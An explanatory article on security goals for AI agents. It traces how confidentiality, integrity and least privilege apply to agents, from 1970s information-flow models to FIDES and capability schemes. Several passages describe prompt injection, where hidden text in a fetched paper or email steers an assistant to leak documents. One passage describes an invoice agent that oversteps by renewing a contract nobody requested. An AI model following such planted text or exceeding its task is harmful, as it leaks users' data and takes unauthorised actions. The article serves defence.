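# Confidentiality, integrity and least privilege as security goals for autonomous AI agents

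## What an agent can do, and the three goals that should limit it

An AI agent is a large language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop until it has finished a task. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending mail. People give agents access to their inboxes, source code and company documents, and the same agents read pages and messages that strangers wrote. Three security goals, all much older than AI agents, should limit what an agent can do. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those allowed to read it. Integrity means that nobody without authority can alter data or steer actions. Least privilege means that each component holds only the permissions its current task needs.

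### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes first-hand how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text. This text, called the context, is the model's entire input at each step. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness runs the call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

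Each new prompt in Codex contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the latest output. A web page that the agent fetched at its third step is therefore still in the prompt when the model drafts an email at the thirtieth. (When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, which may preserve the page's influence.) The prompt also includes a message stating which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask the user first. This message only informs the model. A sandbox, a confined environment that blocks forbidden operations whatever the model requests, enforces the restrictions. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, must provide their own guardrails. OpenAI's *Agent security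 in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a harness does not by itself isolate anything.

An engineer might ask an assistant to compare a confidential design document with published papers from the web and email the result to a partner at another company. The assistant has tools for reading files, fetching web pages and sending mail, all of which run under the engineer's own accounts. It reads the document and fetches some papers from sites the company doesn't control, and the text of both enters its context. It then writes the comparison and requests a mail call, specifying the recipient and body, and the harness carries out the call. In this routine task, the model writes the email with both a company secret and text by strangers in its context, and the email can carry what it writes outside the company.

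### What each goal asks of the loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines confidentiality for agents as covering passwords and access keys, the agent's memory and the user's private data. In the engineer's errand, this means that the partner sees only the design details the engineer meant to share, and nobody else sees any of them. An email to the wrong address would break confidentiality, and so would a web request whose URL contains a phrase from the document, because whoever runs the site can read the request.

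Integrity used to mean mainly that intruders could not change stored data. Kim and colleagues extend it for agents to cover control as well, so that malicious instructions cannot make the agent take actions its user never intended. A paper from the web must not affect who receives the engineer's mail, but it should affect the comparison's conclusions, since that is why the assistant fetched it. Integrity is awkward to enforce because the engineer wants a stranger's text to influence one part of the output but not another.

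Least privilege would limit the assistant to reading one document, fetching public pages and sending one message to one address. With the engineer's whole account, it could read every file and write to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks the goal down into levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, and the exact recipient, path or amount in the call. It also covers how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent passes on to a helper agent. An assistant can do well on one level and badly on another, for instance if it has only a few tools but one of them can send any email to anyone.

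The textbook triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability has availability in place of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists three matching kinds of violation, taken from earlier specialists: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Least privilege is one of the paper's eight design principles, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder see its main use as limiting the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. Strictly, then, a breach of least privilege harms nobody by itself, since an assistant that could open the payroll but never does has leaked nothing.

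Writers on agents rank least privilege equally with confidentiality and integrity for two reasons. The first is that agents are more likely to use permissions they don't need. Conventional software follows paths set by its developers, so an unneeded permission mostly goes unused until somebody finds a bug, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it runs and may try any permission it has. *Authorization Architectures* argues that agents make least privilege more important but also harder to apply, since people want agents for their flexibility and developers are therefore inclined to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. The second reason is that nobody has a dependable way to stop a model from being misled, so developers must rely more on limiting the damage. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats least privilege as a necessary part of any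 defence against such manipulation, but one that needs other layers alongside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its Principle 1 for agents and ties permissions to the current task, so that they change as the task does and any increase needs explicit authorisation.

Promoting least privilege to a security goal is a matter of emphasis, and not everyone lists the same goals. Kim and colleagues keep the classic triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability and add a fourth goal, "contextual security", which requires the material steering an agent to be consistent with the user's task. This goal overlaps heavily with integrity in the wide sense above.

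Some risks to availability are specific to agents. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who provoke expensive calls to outside services, trap an agent in an endless loop or exhaust its memory. Defences can also deny service to the people they protect. A harness that refused every tool call would leak no secrets and follow no attacker's instructions, but it would also be useless. Researchers measure this loss of usefulness through task completion, the share of legitimate tasks an agent finishes, which papers often call utility.

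### Why agents strain all three

Older systems have ways to keep instructions separate from data. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. Databases accept a command separately from the values a visitor types into a form, which prevents SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into the form. A language model has no such separation. The harness can tag each piece of context with a role (system, developer, user and so on) that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the model learns to respect those tags in training, and training makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that the usual remedies try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning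 over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC author more bluntly: "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the fragment of text that a model predicts.

This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. One of the papers in the engineer's errand might contain an instruction for any assistant to send the design document to another address, in type too small for a human reader to notice. The attacker only has to put text on a page that the agent will fetch, and doesn't need access to the engineer's computer or the model. Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and call it direct when the attacker can add text to the user's own input.

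Agents often have to learn from a web page how to use a service, or follow a link because the page tells them to. A rule that the model should never follow instructions it finds in data would therefore be too strict, even if someone could enforce it. The rule also would not secure integrity, because a false measurement in a paper or a fraudster's account number on an invoice can corrupt the result without instructing the model to do anything. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe how such damage spreads. A bad input leads to a bad decision, the decision changes a file or the agent's memory, and the agent later reads the altered state as fact.

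An agent's freedom to choose its own requests creates a separate difficulty, mainly for least privilege. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that with agents there is no app or app developer. A user describes a task in everyday language, the task changes along the way, and someone has to work out from this which permissions the agent should have. Often that person is the user, who may know nothing about security.

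*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that agents reach resources through access controls that engineers designed for people and services. These controls check whether an account may take an action, but not whether the task calls for it. An agent can therefore use its credentials to exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

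### The confused deputy

Users could misuse a program's permissions long before language models existed. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a statistics file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the company's bills.

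Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its home directory, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a person who lacks it.

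Narrowing the compiler's write permission would have only partly solved the problem. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, the bills would have been safe, but the user could still have named the statistics file and had the compiler overwrite it. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler uses its own capability for the statistics file. A user without a capability for the bills cannot make the compiler overwrite them.

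Like the compiler, an agent holds the engineer's authority, in this case over files and mail, while it reads text from people who have none. The risk is greater for an agent because the compiler was misled by a single file name, while text from the wrong person can determine an agent's entire next action. The NCSC therefore proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as a form of code injection.

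### Checking actions outside the model

If the deputy will sometimes be confused, something else has to check its actions. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, developed this idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and even to program it. His panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test. The operating systems of the day were far too large, with more than 100,000 instructions, much of that code running with unlimited privileges, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate them.

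The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. These parts are called trusted because a fault in one can undo the guarantees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor inside the base, and leaves the model outside as an untrusted component. Untrusted means that the security argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, whether a bad request results from an attacker, a mistake or a goal of the model's own that its makers did not intend. Operating systems have long treated ordinary programs this way. The monitor must also withstand any request the model can produce, because the model counts as a possible attacker of the monitor.

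In the engineer's errand, the planted line might fool the model completely, so that it requests an email to the stranger's address. A monitor that permits email only to the partner's address refuses the call, so by this standard no violation has occurred. A model that is harder to fool still helps, because it makes fewer such requests, but the guarantee does not depend on it. Using a second language model as the monitor would lose much of this benefit. Its appeal is that it could interpret a policy written in everyday language, but an attacker can write text to fool it too, and nobody can test it in the way Anderson had in mind.

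Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, likewise want every message in and out of an agent to pass a check, but they note that hand-written access rules soon become outdated as the agent learns new facts and changes its plans. A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, and ensuring that the policy matches what the user meant is an open research problem. In the errand, for example, the assistant emails the partner as instructed, and the call goes through because the address is correct. But a check on addresses cannot determine whether the email may include a particular paragraph of the design document. That requires rules about where information may travel, which computer scientists began to write down in the 1970s.

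## Formal models of secrecy, integrity and privilege from before agents

Ordinary file permissions control who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates the gap with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the file and, as the copy's owner, give Harry access. He may even do so unknowingly, if he uses a text editor written by Harry that makes the copy in the background. A program that does its advertised job but also does something harmful is called a Trojan horse. Nobody can realistically guarantee that users never run one, so the models of the 1970s attached restrictions to the information itself and did not let users or their programs change them.

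### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a general mathematical model of a computer system, with precise notions of security and compromise. The two rules that now carry their names took shape over this and later reports. In these rules a subject *s* is a running program that acts for some user, and an object *o* is anything that holds information, such as a file. Each has a secrecy label λ, for instance unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Biba proposed matching rules for integrity in 1977, with a label ω for how trustworthy the subject or object is. In Sandhu's simplified notation, the rules are:

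| | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| *s* may read *o* only if | λ(s) ≥ λ(o) | ω(s) ≤ ω(o) |
| *s* may write *o* only if | λ(s) ≤ λ(o) | ω(s) ≥ ω(o) |

The Bell–LaPadula read rule stops a program at the unclassified level from opening a secret file. The write rule, known as the star property, stops a program at the secret level from writing to an unclassified file, because it might put secrets there. Suppose Tom and Dick have secret clearance and Harry has none. If Dick runs Harry's editor at the secret level, any copy it makes of Tom's secret file is also secret, so Harry cannot open it. If Dick runs the editor at the unclassified level, it cannot read Tom's file. The protection holds whatever the editor's code does, but it works only between levels, so it would fail if Harry also had secret clearance. People with clearance can still write unclassified memos, but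 they have to log in at the unclassified level first.

Biba's rules deal with sabotage. Thousands of programs might usefully read a military database of transport routes, but very few should be able to change it, and a single secrecy label cannot express both facts. Under Biba's strict rules, a program may read only what is at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to what is no more trustworthy, so a trusted program could not open a stranger's web page. Biba also described a looser version that restricts writing but lets a program read anything, so the program must check its own inputs. An agent that reads the open web and relies on its model to ignore bad instructions is in much the same position.

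The table's two columns differ only in the direction of the inequalities. Sandhu argues that this difference is only a convention, because nothing requires high integrity to be at the top of the scale. Turning the scale upside down turns Biba's rules into Bell and LaPadula's. Both sets of rules let information move in only one direction, so a system that can enforce one can enforce the other after someone relabels its files. A system can also apply both at once, with separate labels, but each program can then read or write fewer files.

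Neither set of rules covers every way for information to move. A secret program can claim a large share of the computer's memory, and an unclassified program can detect this when its own request for memory fails. Sandhu puts the capacity of such covert channels at up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to limit them. The rules also don't specify when labels may change. McLean (1987) illustrated this with an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level and then granting access, yet never enters a state that breaks either Bell–LaPadula rule. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly keeps labels fixed, but McLean answered that the original contains no such principle and that a model with fixed labels would be too restrictive.

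These models assume very little about a program's code, because it may be hostile. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes them as assuming that labels exist before anyone uses the data and survive that use. When the assistant in the engineer's errand writes a paragraph based on a confidential design and a public paper, the new text has no label until something outside the model assigns one.

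### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how to label information combined from different security classes. Her model has a set of classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and a join operator ⊕ that gives the class of the combined information.

She argued that the flow relation has to be a partial order, which means it has three properties. Information can flow from any class to itself, since copying a value onto itself is harmless. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what the policy forbids in one. If information can flow both ways between two classes, they are the same class. The order is only partial because the policy may forbid flow in either direction between some classes, such as medical and financial records.

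The join has to be the least upper bound of the two classes. It must be an upper bound, at least as strict as each input's class, because both inputs must be able to flow into the result. Denning's example is the sum *a* + *b*. If *b* is zero, the sum is a copy of *a*, so a policy that let the sum go where *a* could not would leak *a*. The join is the least such bound because anything that may receive *a* and *b* separately could combine them itself, so a stricter label would add no protection. With a finite set of classes and a lowest class for public information, these conditions make the classes a lattice.

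For example, a label can list the permitted readers. Information may flow to a label that removes readers but never to one that adds them. If a summary draws on one document with the readers {A, B, C} and another with {B, C, D}, its label is the join, which is the intersection {B, C}. A is excluded because A may not read the second document, and D because D may not read the first. The label {B} would also be safe, but it would exclude C unnecessarily. In the engineer's errand, everyone may read the public papers, so they add no restriction, and the comparison inherits the design document's readers. The partner may receive the comparison only if the partner is on that list or somebody with authority loosens the label.

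Information can also flow without any copying. Denning's example is the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", where *b* starts with some other value. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She calls this an implicit flow and handles it by including the label of the condition in the label of everything the branch might write. An assistant that sends a harmless message only when a secret file contains a certain word likewise reveals something about the file.

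Denning considered the main difficulty to be detecting every operation that causes a flow. For conventional programs the source code helps, because it shows every branch, including those that do not run. Her approach assumes that a tool can analyse this code. A language model has no comparable list of assignments and branches, so the cautious choice is to label its output with the join of the labels on everything in its context.

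### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, approached the problem from the other end. They defined security by what an observer must be unable to detect, and left the reads and writes to the designer. Their model is a machine to which users issue commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let wᵤ be what user *u* sees after it. For a group of users G, let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. G does not interfere with a second group G′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′,

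wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

In other words, G′ sees exactly what it would have seen if G had done nothing. The definition also applies to sets of commands. If the commands that create, change and delete a file do not interfere with *u*, and the file did not exist at the start, *u* will always get the answer that the file does not exist, whatever other users have done to it.

This definition catches the memory trick described above, because the observer sees the failed memory request. But it is hard to enforce with a monitor that watches the system run. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that simply outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture security properties. For example, whether an email that reads "see you at three" leaks anything depends on whether the sender would have written something else had the secret been different, and checking that requires comparing at least two runs.

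Most useful systems violate noninterference. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one, and a published average depends on every salary in it. The engineer's comparison must depend on the confidential design, so strict noninterference between the document and the partner would forbid the task. Goguen and Meseguer anticipated some of this. Their framework can express conditional policies, including downgrading, and does not assume that permitted flows are transitive. Reid, in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, describes a 1992 SRI report as the accepted extension to cases where secrets may reach the public only through a particular intermediary.

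Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same outputs. A language model usually samples its output at random, so two runs can differ even when the secret is the same, and comparing them requires probabilities. The definition also relies on knowing which user issued each command, and it is unclear whether a tool call prompted by a web page should count as the user's or the page author's.

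### Floating labels and label creep

If labels are fixed, someone has to choose a program's level before it starts. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, raised the label as the work went on. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, published the design in 1969, several years before Bell and LaPadula's work. Each session began at the lowest level. Whenever the user opened a file, the system set the session's level to the higher of its current level and the file's:

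level after opening = max(level before, level of file)

The system also added the file's categories, such as project names, to those it had already collected. Any new file took the accumulated label, which Weissman called the high-water mark. The mark never fell during a session, so a user who had read a top-secret report could not then create an unclassified file in that session. Weissman reported that the system rarely classified a file too low but tended to classify files too high when users created them late in a session.

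Schaefer, who worked on the system and travelled to the Pentagon every week, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that users found the policy confusing and frustrating. The worst problem, in his account, was that people created or edited files that others could not open afterwards. He says a new file's readers were the intersection of the reader lists of all the files opened in the session, as in the {B, C} example, so the list soon shrank to one name. In Weissman's paper, a new file is instead private to its creator from the beginning, which has the same effect. Landwehr, who surveyed security models for the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1981, judged the interface acceptable to users, partly on the basis of conversations with Schaefer and Weissman. The evidence on how much users suffered is therefore mixed, but it is clear that the trouble came from the limits on who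 could read new files.

This leads to label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block useful work. The usual example is a shared dictionary, in a variant that also raises the labels of existing files. Someone writing a confidential memo looks up a word, and the dictionary becomes confidential. Its label rises again when a colleague uses it for a secret report and a third person for a top-secret briefing, until hardly anyone may use it. Integrity labels can drift in the same way. Biba considered a low-water mark, under which a program's integrity falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. A program could thereby lose the right to change files it needed, and it could recover only by starting again. An agent under this rule would become untrusted as soon as it fetched a web page.

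A floating-label system labels everything a program writes as if it contained everything the program has read. This is tolerable for short jobs that use a few related files, but it works much less well for an agent that keeps hundreds of documents in one long context.

### Declassification, endorsement and robust declassification

Landwehr warned that routine overclassification would lead to routine downgrading, which would make mistakes and deliberate leaks harder to notice. Systems need deliberate ways to loosen labels, and each is an exception to the lattice.

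Declassification is an authorised loosening of a secrecy label. Sandhu describes a sanitising program that may receive secret data and write public data, although secret data may not flow directly to the public. This breaks Denning's transitivity, so designers typically handle declassification outside the lattice. A common shortcut was to declare the sanitiser a "trusted process" and exempt it from the rules. Goguen and Meseguer thought this needlessly dangerous and wanted designers to specify exactly what such a program may release, then verify that it releases nothing else. Landwehr doubted that anyone could build a fully general sanitiser, but expected automatic methods for sanitising highly formatted information within a few years.

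Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, is the authorised raising of a trust label. Accounting software might accept the total on a supplier's invoice after checking that it is a number and matches the purchase order. The strength of the endorsement depends on the check. Confirming that a field contains a number stops it from carrying an instruction, but the number may still be wrong.

Declassification becomes riskier when an attacker can influence it. Zdancewic and Myers addressed this in 2001 with robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can change some of a system's inputs learns no more than one who only watches. For example, suppose a program deliberately reveals whether a guess matches a stored password. An attacker who can replace the stored password with another secret can use this authorised release to test guesses about that secret. Later work enforced the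 property in programming languages by requiring trusted labels on both the data to be released and the decision to release it.

The errand has the same weakness. The engineer has authorised the assistant to send some design details to the partner. If text in a fetched paper can affect which details the assistant picks, someone outside the company helps decide what leaves it, even though the email goes to the right address. Confidentiality therefore depends on integrity here. All three mechanisms assume that a programmer has marked the points of release or acceptance in the code. An agent that chooses its actions as it runs has no such points unless the harness provides them.

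### Clark and Wilson's transactions

Clark and Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that security levels suit businesses poorly. Companies worry mostly about fraud and error, so they care more about how people change the accounts than about who reads them.

In Clark and Wilson's model, users cannot edit important data directly. They can only run approved procedures, called well-formed transactions, that take the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a procedure that takes money from one account must add the same amount elsewhere. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data and refuses every other combination. Separate checks confirm that the books still balance.

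The second part is separation of duty. If different employees order goods, record their arrival and approve payment, nobody can pay for an imaginary delivery without an accomplice. Similarly, whoever certifies a software procedure may not run it. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended a similar principle, called separation of privilege, in 1975. They compared it to a safe-deposit box with two keys, where no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the box.

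Clark and Wilson also allowed for untrusted input, which Biba's strict rules would exclude. A certified procedure may accept typed input if, for every possible value, it either produces valid data or rejects the input. This amounts to endorsement by certified code, and it suits agents fairly well. An agent can read a stranger's invoice and request a payment, while a conventional program checks the purchase order and a second employee approves the transfer. Certification requires someone to establish in advance how a procedure will behave on any input. That is realistic for a small payment program but not for a language model, so the agent should be allowed to request transactions but should not be one of the certified procedures.

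### Least privilege and its companion principles

The models above regulate where information goes or how it changes. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles are less formal and focus more on the authority a program holds. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely.

The military counterpart of least privilege is the need-to-know rule. Complete mediation means checking every access, which Anderson required of the reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to start-up and recovery as well, and noted that it needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were suspicious of systems that remember an earlier approval to save time, because the person's authority may have changed since. The same objection applies to an agent's "always allow" button.

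Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for them is that mistakes in the rules are then safer and easier to notice. If the engineer's company lists permitted recipients and forgets the partner, the email fails and the engineer notices immediately. If the company instead lists forbidden recipients, an email to an attacker missing from the list goes through and probably nobody notices.

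Psychological acceptability requires that people can apply the protection routinely and correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors whenever users had to translate what they wanted into a very different specification language. This limits how strictly engineers can apply least privilege in practice. A policy that lists every file, address and web page for a task may be ideal in theory, but an engineer has to write it or at least understand it.

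Applying least privilege also requires knowing what access a job needs. Wei and Xiong point out that an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. To write a report from approved records, for example, an agent could work on the user's own machine or send the records to an outside analysis service. Granting only the permissions needed for the second plan would satisfy the principle as usually stated, but it would allow a disclosure that the first plan avoids.

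### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder call an unforgeable ticket. Landwehr relates capabilities to the more familiar access control lists using a table with a row for each program, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list stores one column, which shows the programs that may use a file, while a capability list stores one row, which shows a program's permissions.

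A capability is a piece of authority that a program can hold, narrow and pass on. A harness could give the assistant one capability to send a single message to the partner and another to read the design document. If the assistant hands part of the work to a helper agent, it could pass on a version of the reading capability that covers only one page and expires in ten minutes. Wei and Xiong note that passing a capability on is easy but narrowing it is harder. One solution is the macaroon, a token that lets any holder add conditions, such as an expiry time, that nobody can remove.

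Revoking authority is also difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the dilemma of an owner who withdraws access while someone is using a file. Waiting may expose sensitive data, but cutting the person off may ruin their work. Predicting where authority will end up can be even harder. To find out whether a user could ever read a file, one has to check whether the user can change the file's permissions, then whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. Denning cites a proof by Harrison and colleagues that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether a right will eventually leak to a given program.

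Capabilities also do not control information after a program has read it. The assistant needs one capability to read the design document and another to write to the partner, and with both it can send the partner the entire document. Saltzer and Schroeder called control after release "putting strings on information" and considered it a separate and rarer function, with ADEPT-50 as one of the few examples.

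According to Wei and Xiong, capabilities and access tables assume that trusted code fixes the set of requests. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer could specify in the code which capability went with which file, and the choice would be the same on every run. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use, and for what, after reading whatever is in its context. An agent can still do only the damage its capabilities allow, but they cannot ensure that it uses them for the purpose the engineer intended.

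## What can be proved about an agent's secrecy, integrity and authority

Researchers have adapted the older models to agents in two main ways. One is to label everything in the agent loop and check the labels before each tool call, following Denning's lattice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft did this in FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The other is to extend the idea of capabilities by specifying in advance what a task may read, reveal, change or spend. Wei and Xiong do this in their Agentic Access Control (AGAC) model. Both systems have formal guarantees, but each guarantee depends on assumptions about labels, policies or tools that someone has to ensure are true in practice.

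### How FIDES labels the agent loop

Costa and colleagues divide an agent's software into a planner and a planning loop. The planner receives the latest message, which may be the user's request, the model's reply or a tool's result, and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish and answer the user. The loop carries out the action and passes the result back to the planner as the next message. The simplest version, which they call the basic planner, is an ordinary agent loop that keeps every message in its history and runs any tool call the model requests.

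The attacker in this setting can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot alter the user's messages, the model or the tool descriptions.

Every message, tool call and argument has a label with two parts. The secrecy part lists the permitted readers, and these lists combine as in Denning's lattice. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted. The user's request normally starts out trusted and public. A model's reply combines the labels of everything in the history. A tool's result combines the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. With the basic planner, one untrusted email in the history therefore makes every later reply untrusted.

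The loop checks these labels against two policies before it runs a call:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of permitted readers, then *R* must be a subset of *S*.

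Each policy covers a gap in the other. In the engineer's errand, the permitted-flow policy stops the assistant from emailing the design document to a stranger, whatever instructions a fetched paper contains. But those instructions could still lead the assistant to send the partner something misleading, since the partner is a permitted reader. The trusted-action policy would block that email, because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. On its own, though, the trusted-action policy lets the assistant send data to people outside the reader list, provided no untrusted text influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues treat this as a form of robust declassification, on the assumption that a disclosure chosen in a trusted context is intentional.

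Requiring both policies for every message would block a lot of ordinary work. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let most tools that send messages run if either policy was satisfied. They also tightened the permitted-flow check to reject messages containing untrusted links, because a link can carry data to an outside web server.

### Explicit secrecy and the leaks it allows

The confidentiality guarantee for this loop is a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ be the stored data at the start of a run, and let *g* be the combined effect of the run's tool calls on that data. Write *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂ when two sets of data agree on everything public, though their secrets may differ. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every *d*₂ with *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂,

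g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

If the property holds, repeating the same steps on data with different secrets would leave the same public record. It is meant to rule out direct flows, such as copying a salary from a private file into a public one.

However, the definition holds the steps fixed, and the choice of steps can itself reveal a secret. Suppose an agent reads a confidential takeover plan and books a publicly listed meeting room only if the deal is going ahead. Anyone who sees the booking learns that the deal is on, even though the booking contains nothing secret and repeating it with a different plan in the file would produce the same booking. This is Denning's implicit flow again. It can reveal more than a yes or no, since an agent that picks one of 256 harmless calls can convey eight bits. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets. The formal treatment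 also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, which deployed models usually don't.

Noninterference would rule out leaks through the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive. They argue it would effectively ban any tool that may write public data from running after any tool that may have read a secret. Once the engineer's assistant had opened the design document, it could no longer fetch a paper from the web, because the website's owner could see the visit. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

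Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) showed in *The LLMbda Calculus* that a stronger guarantee is possible if the program can keep its conversations separate. They designed a small programming language for agents in which a program can branch off a temporary conversation, let the model read something sensitive there, and then return to the original conversation with its history and label unchanged. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the run, and they checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The theorem also allows for a model that samples its replies at random.

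The theorem is a form of noninterference, except that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. For example, if the interpreter stops a program to prevent a leak, the stop may itself reveal something. Garby and colleagues limit this effect. For two runs that differ only in their secrets, the probability distributions of what an observer might see differ by at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. If each run fails to finish 10 percent of the time, no observation can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one than in the other.

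The objection to noninterference is strongest for an agent that keeps everything in one long conversation. Separating conversations makes this stronger property more practical, but developers have to build the separation into their programs and mark each point where untrusted data may become trusted. Garby and colleagues also argue that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. That is a serious problem for agents, since almost any text a model reads can affect what it does next.

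### Hiding data from the planner

Labels alone would make an agent safe but often useless, because the trusted-action policy would refuse every consequential call after the agent read one untrusted email. FIDES avoids this by keeping such material out of the history. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks each part's label to see whether adding that part would make the history's label stricter. If it would, FIDES stores the part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the stored text, with its original label, just before checking and running the call.

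Hiding data this way lets the agent move text around but not summarise it or answer questions about it. For those tasks, FIDES uses a quarantined model, a second language model that can read the hidden text but has no tools. Only the planner's model, which doesn't read the untrusted text, can call tools. Programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". FIDES stores the quarantined model's answer in another variable.

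One of the paper's examples is a request to summarise the user's top three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The basic planner would read the emails into its history, so the decision to send the message would come from an untrusted context. FIDES completes the task in three steps:

1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES stores the emails in a variable because strangers may have written them.
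2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool, taking the recipient from the user's request and giving the second variable as the message.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The decision to post the message and the choice of recipient depend only on the user's request. The email can still corrupt the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but then the agent could not send a summary of untrusted emails.

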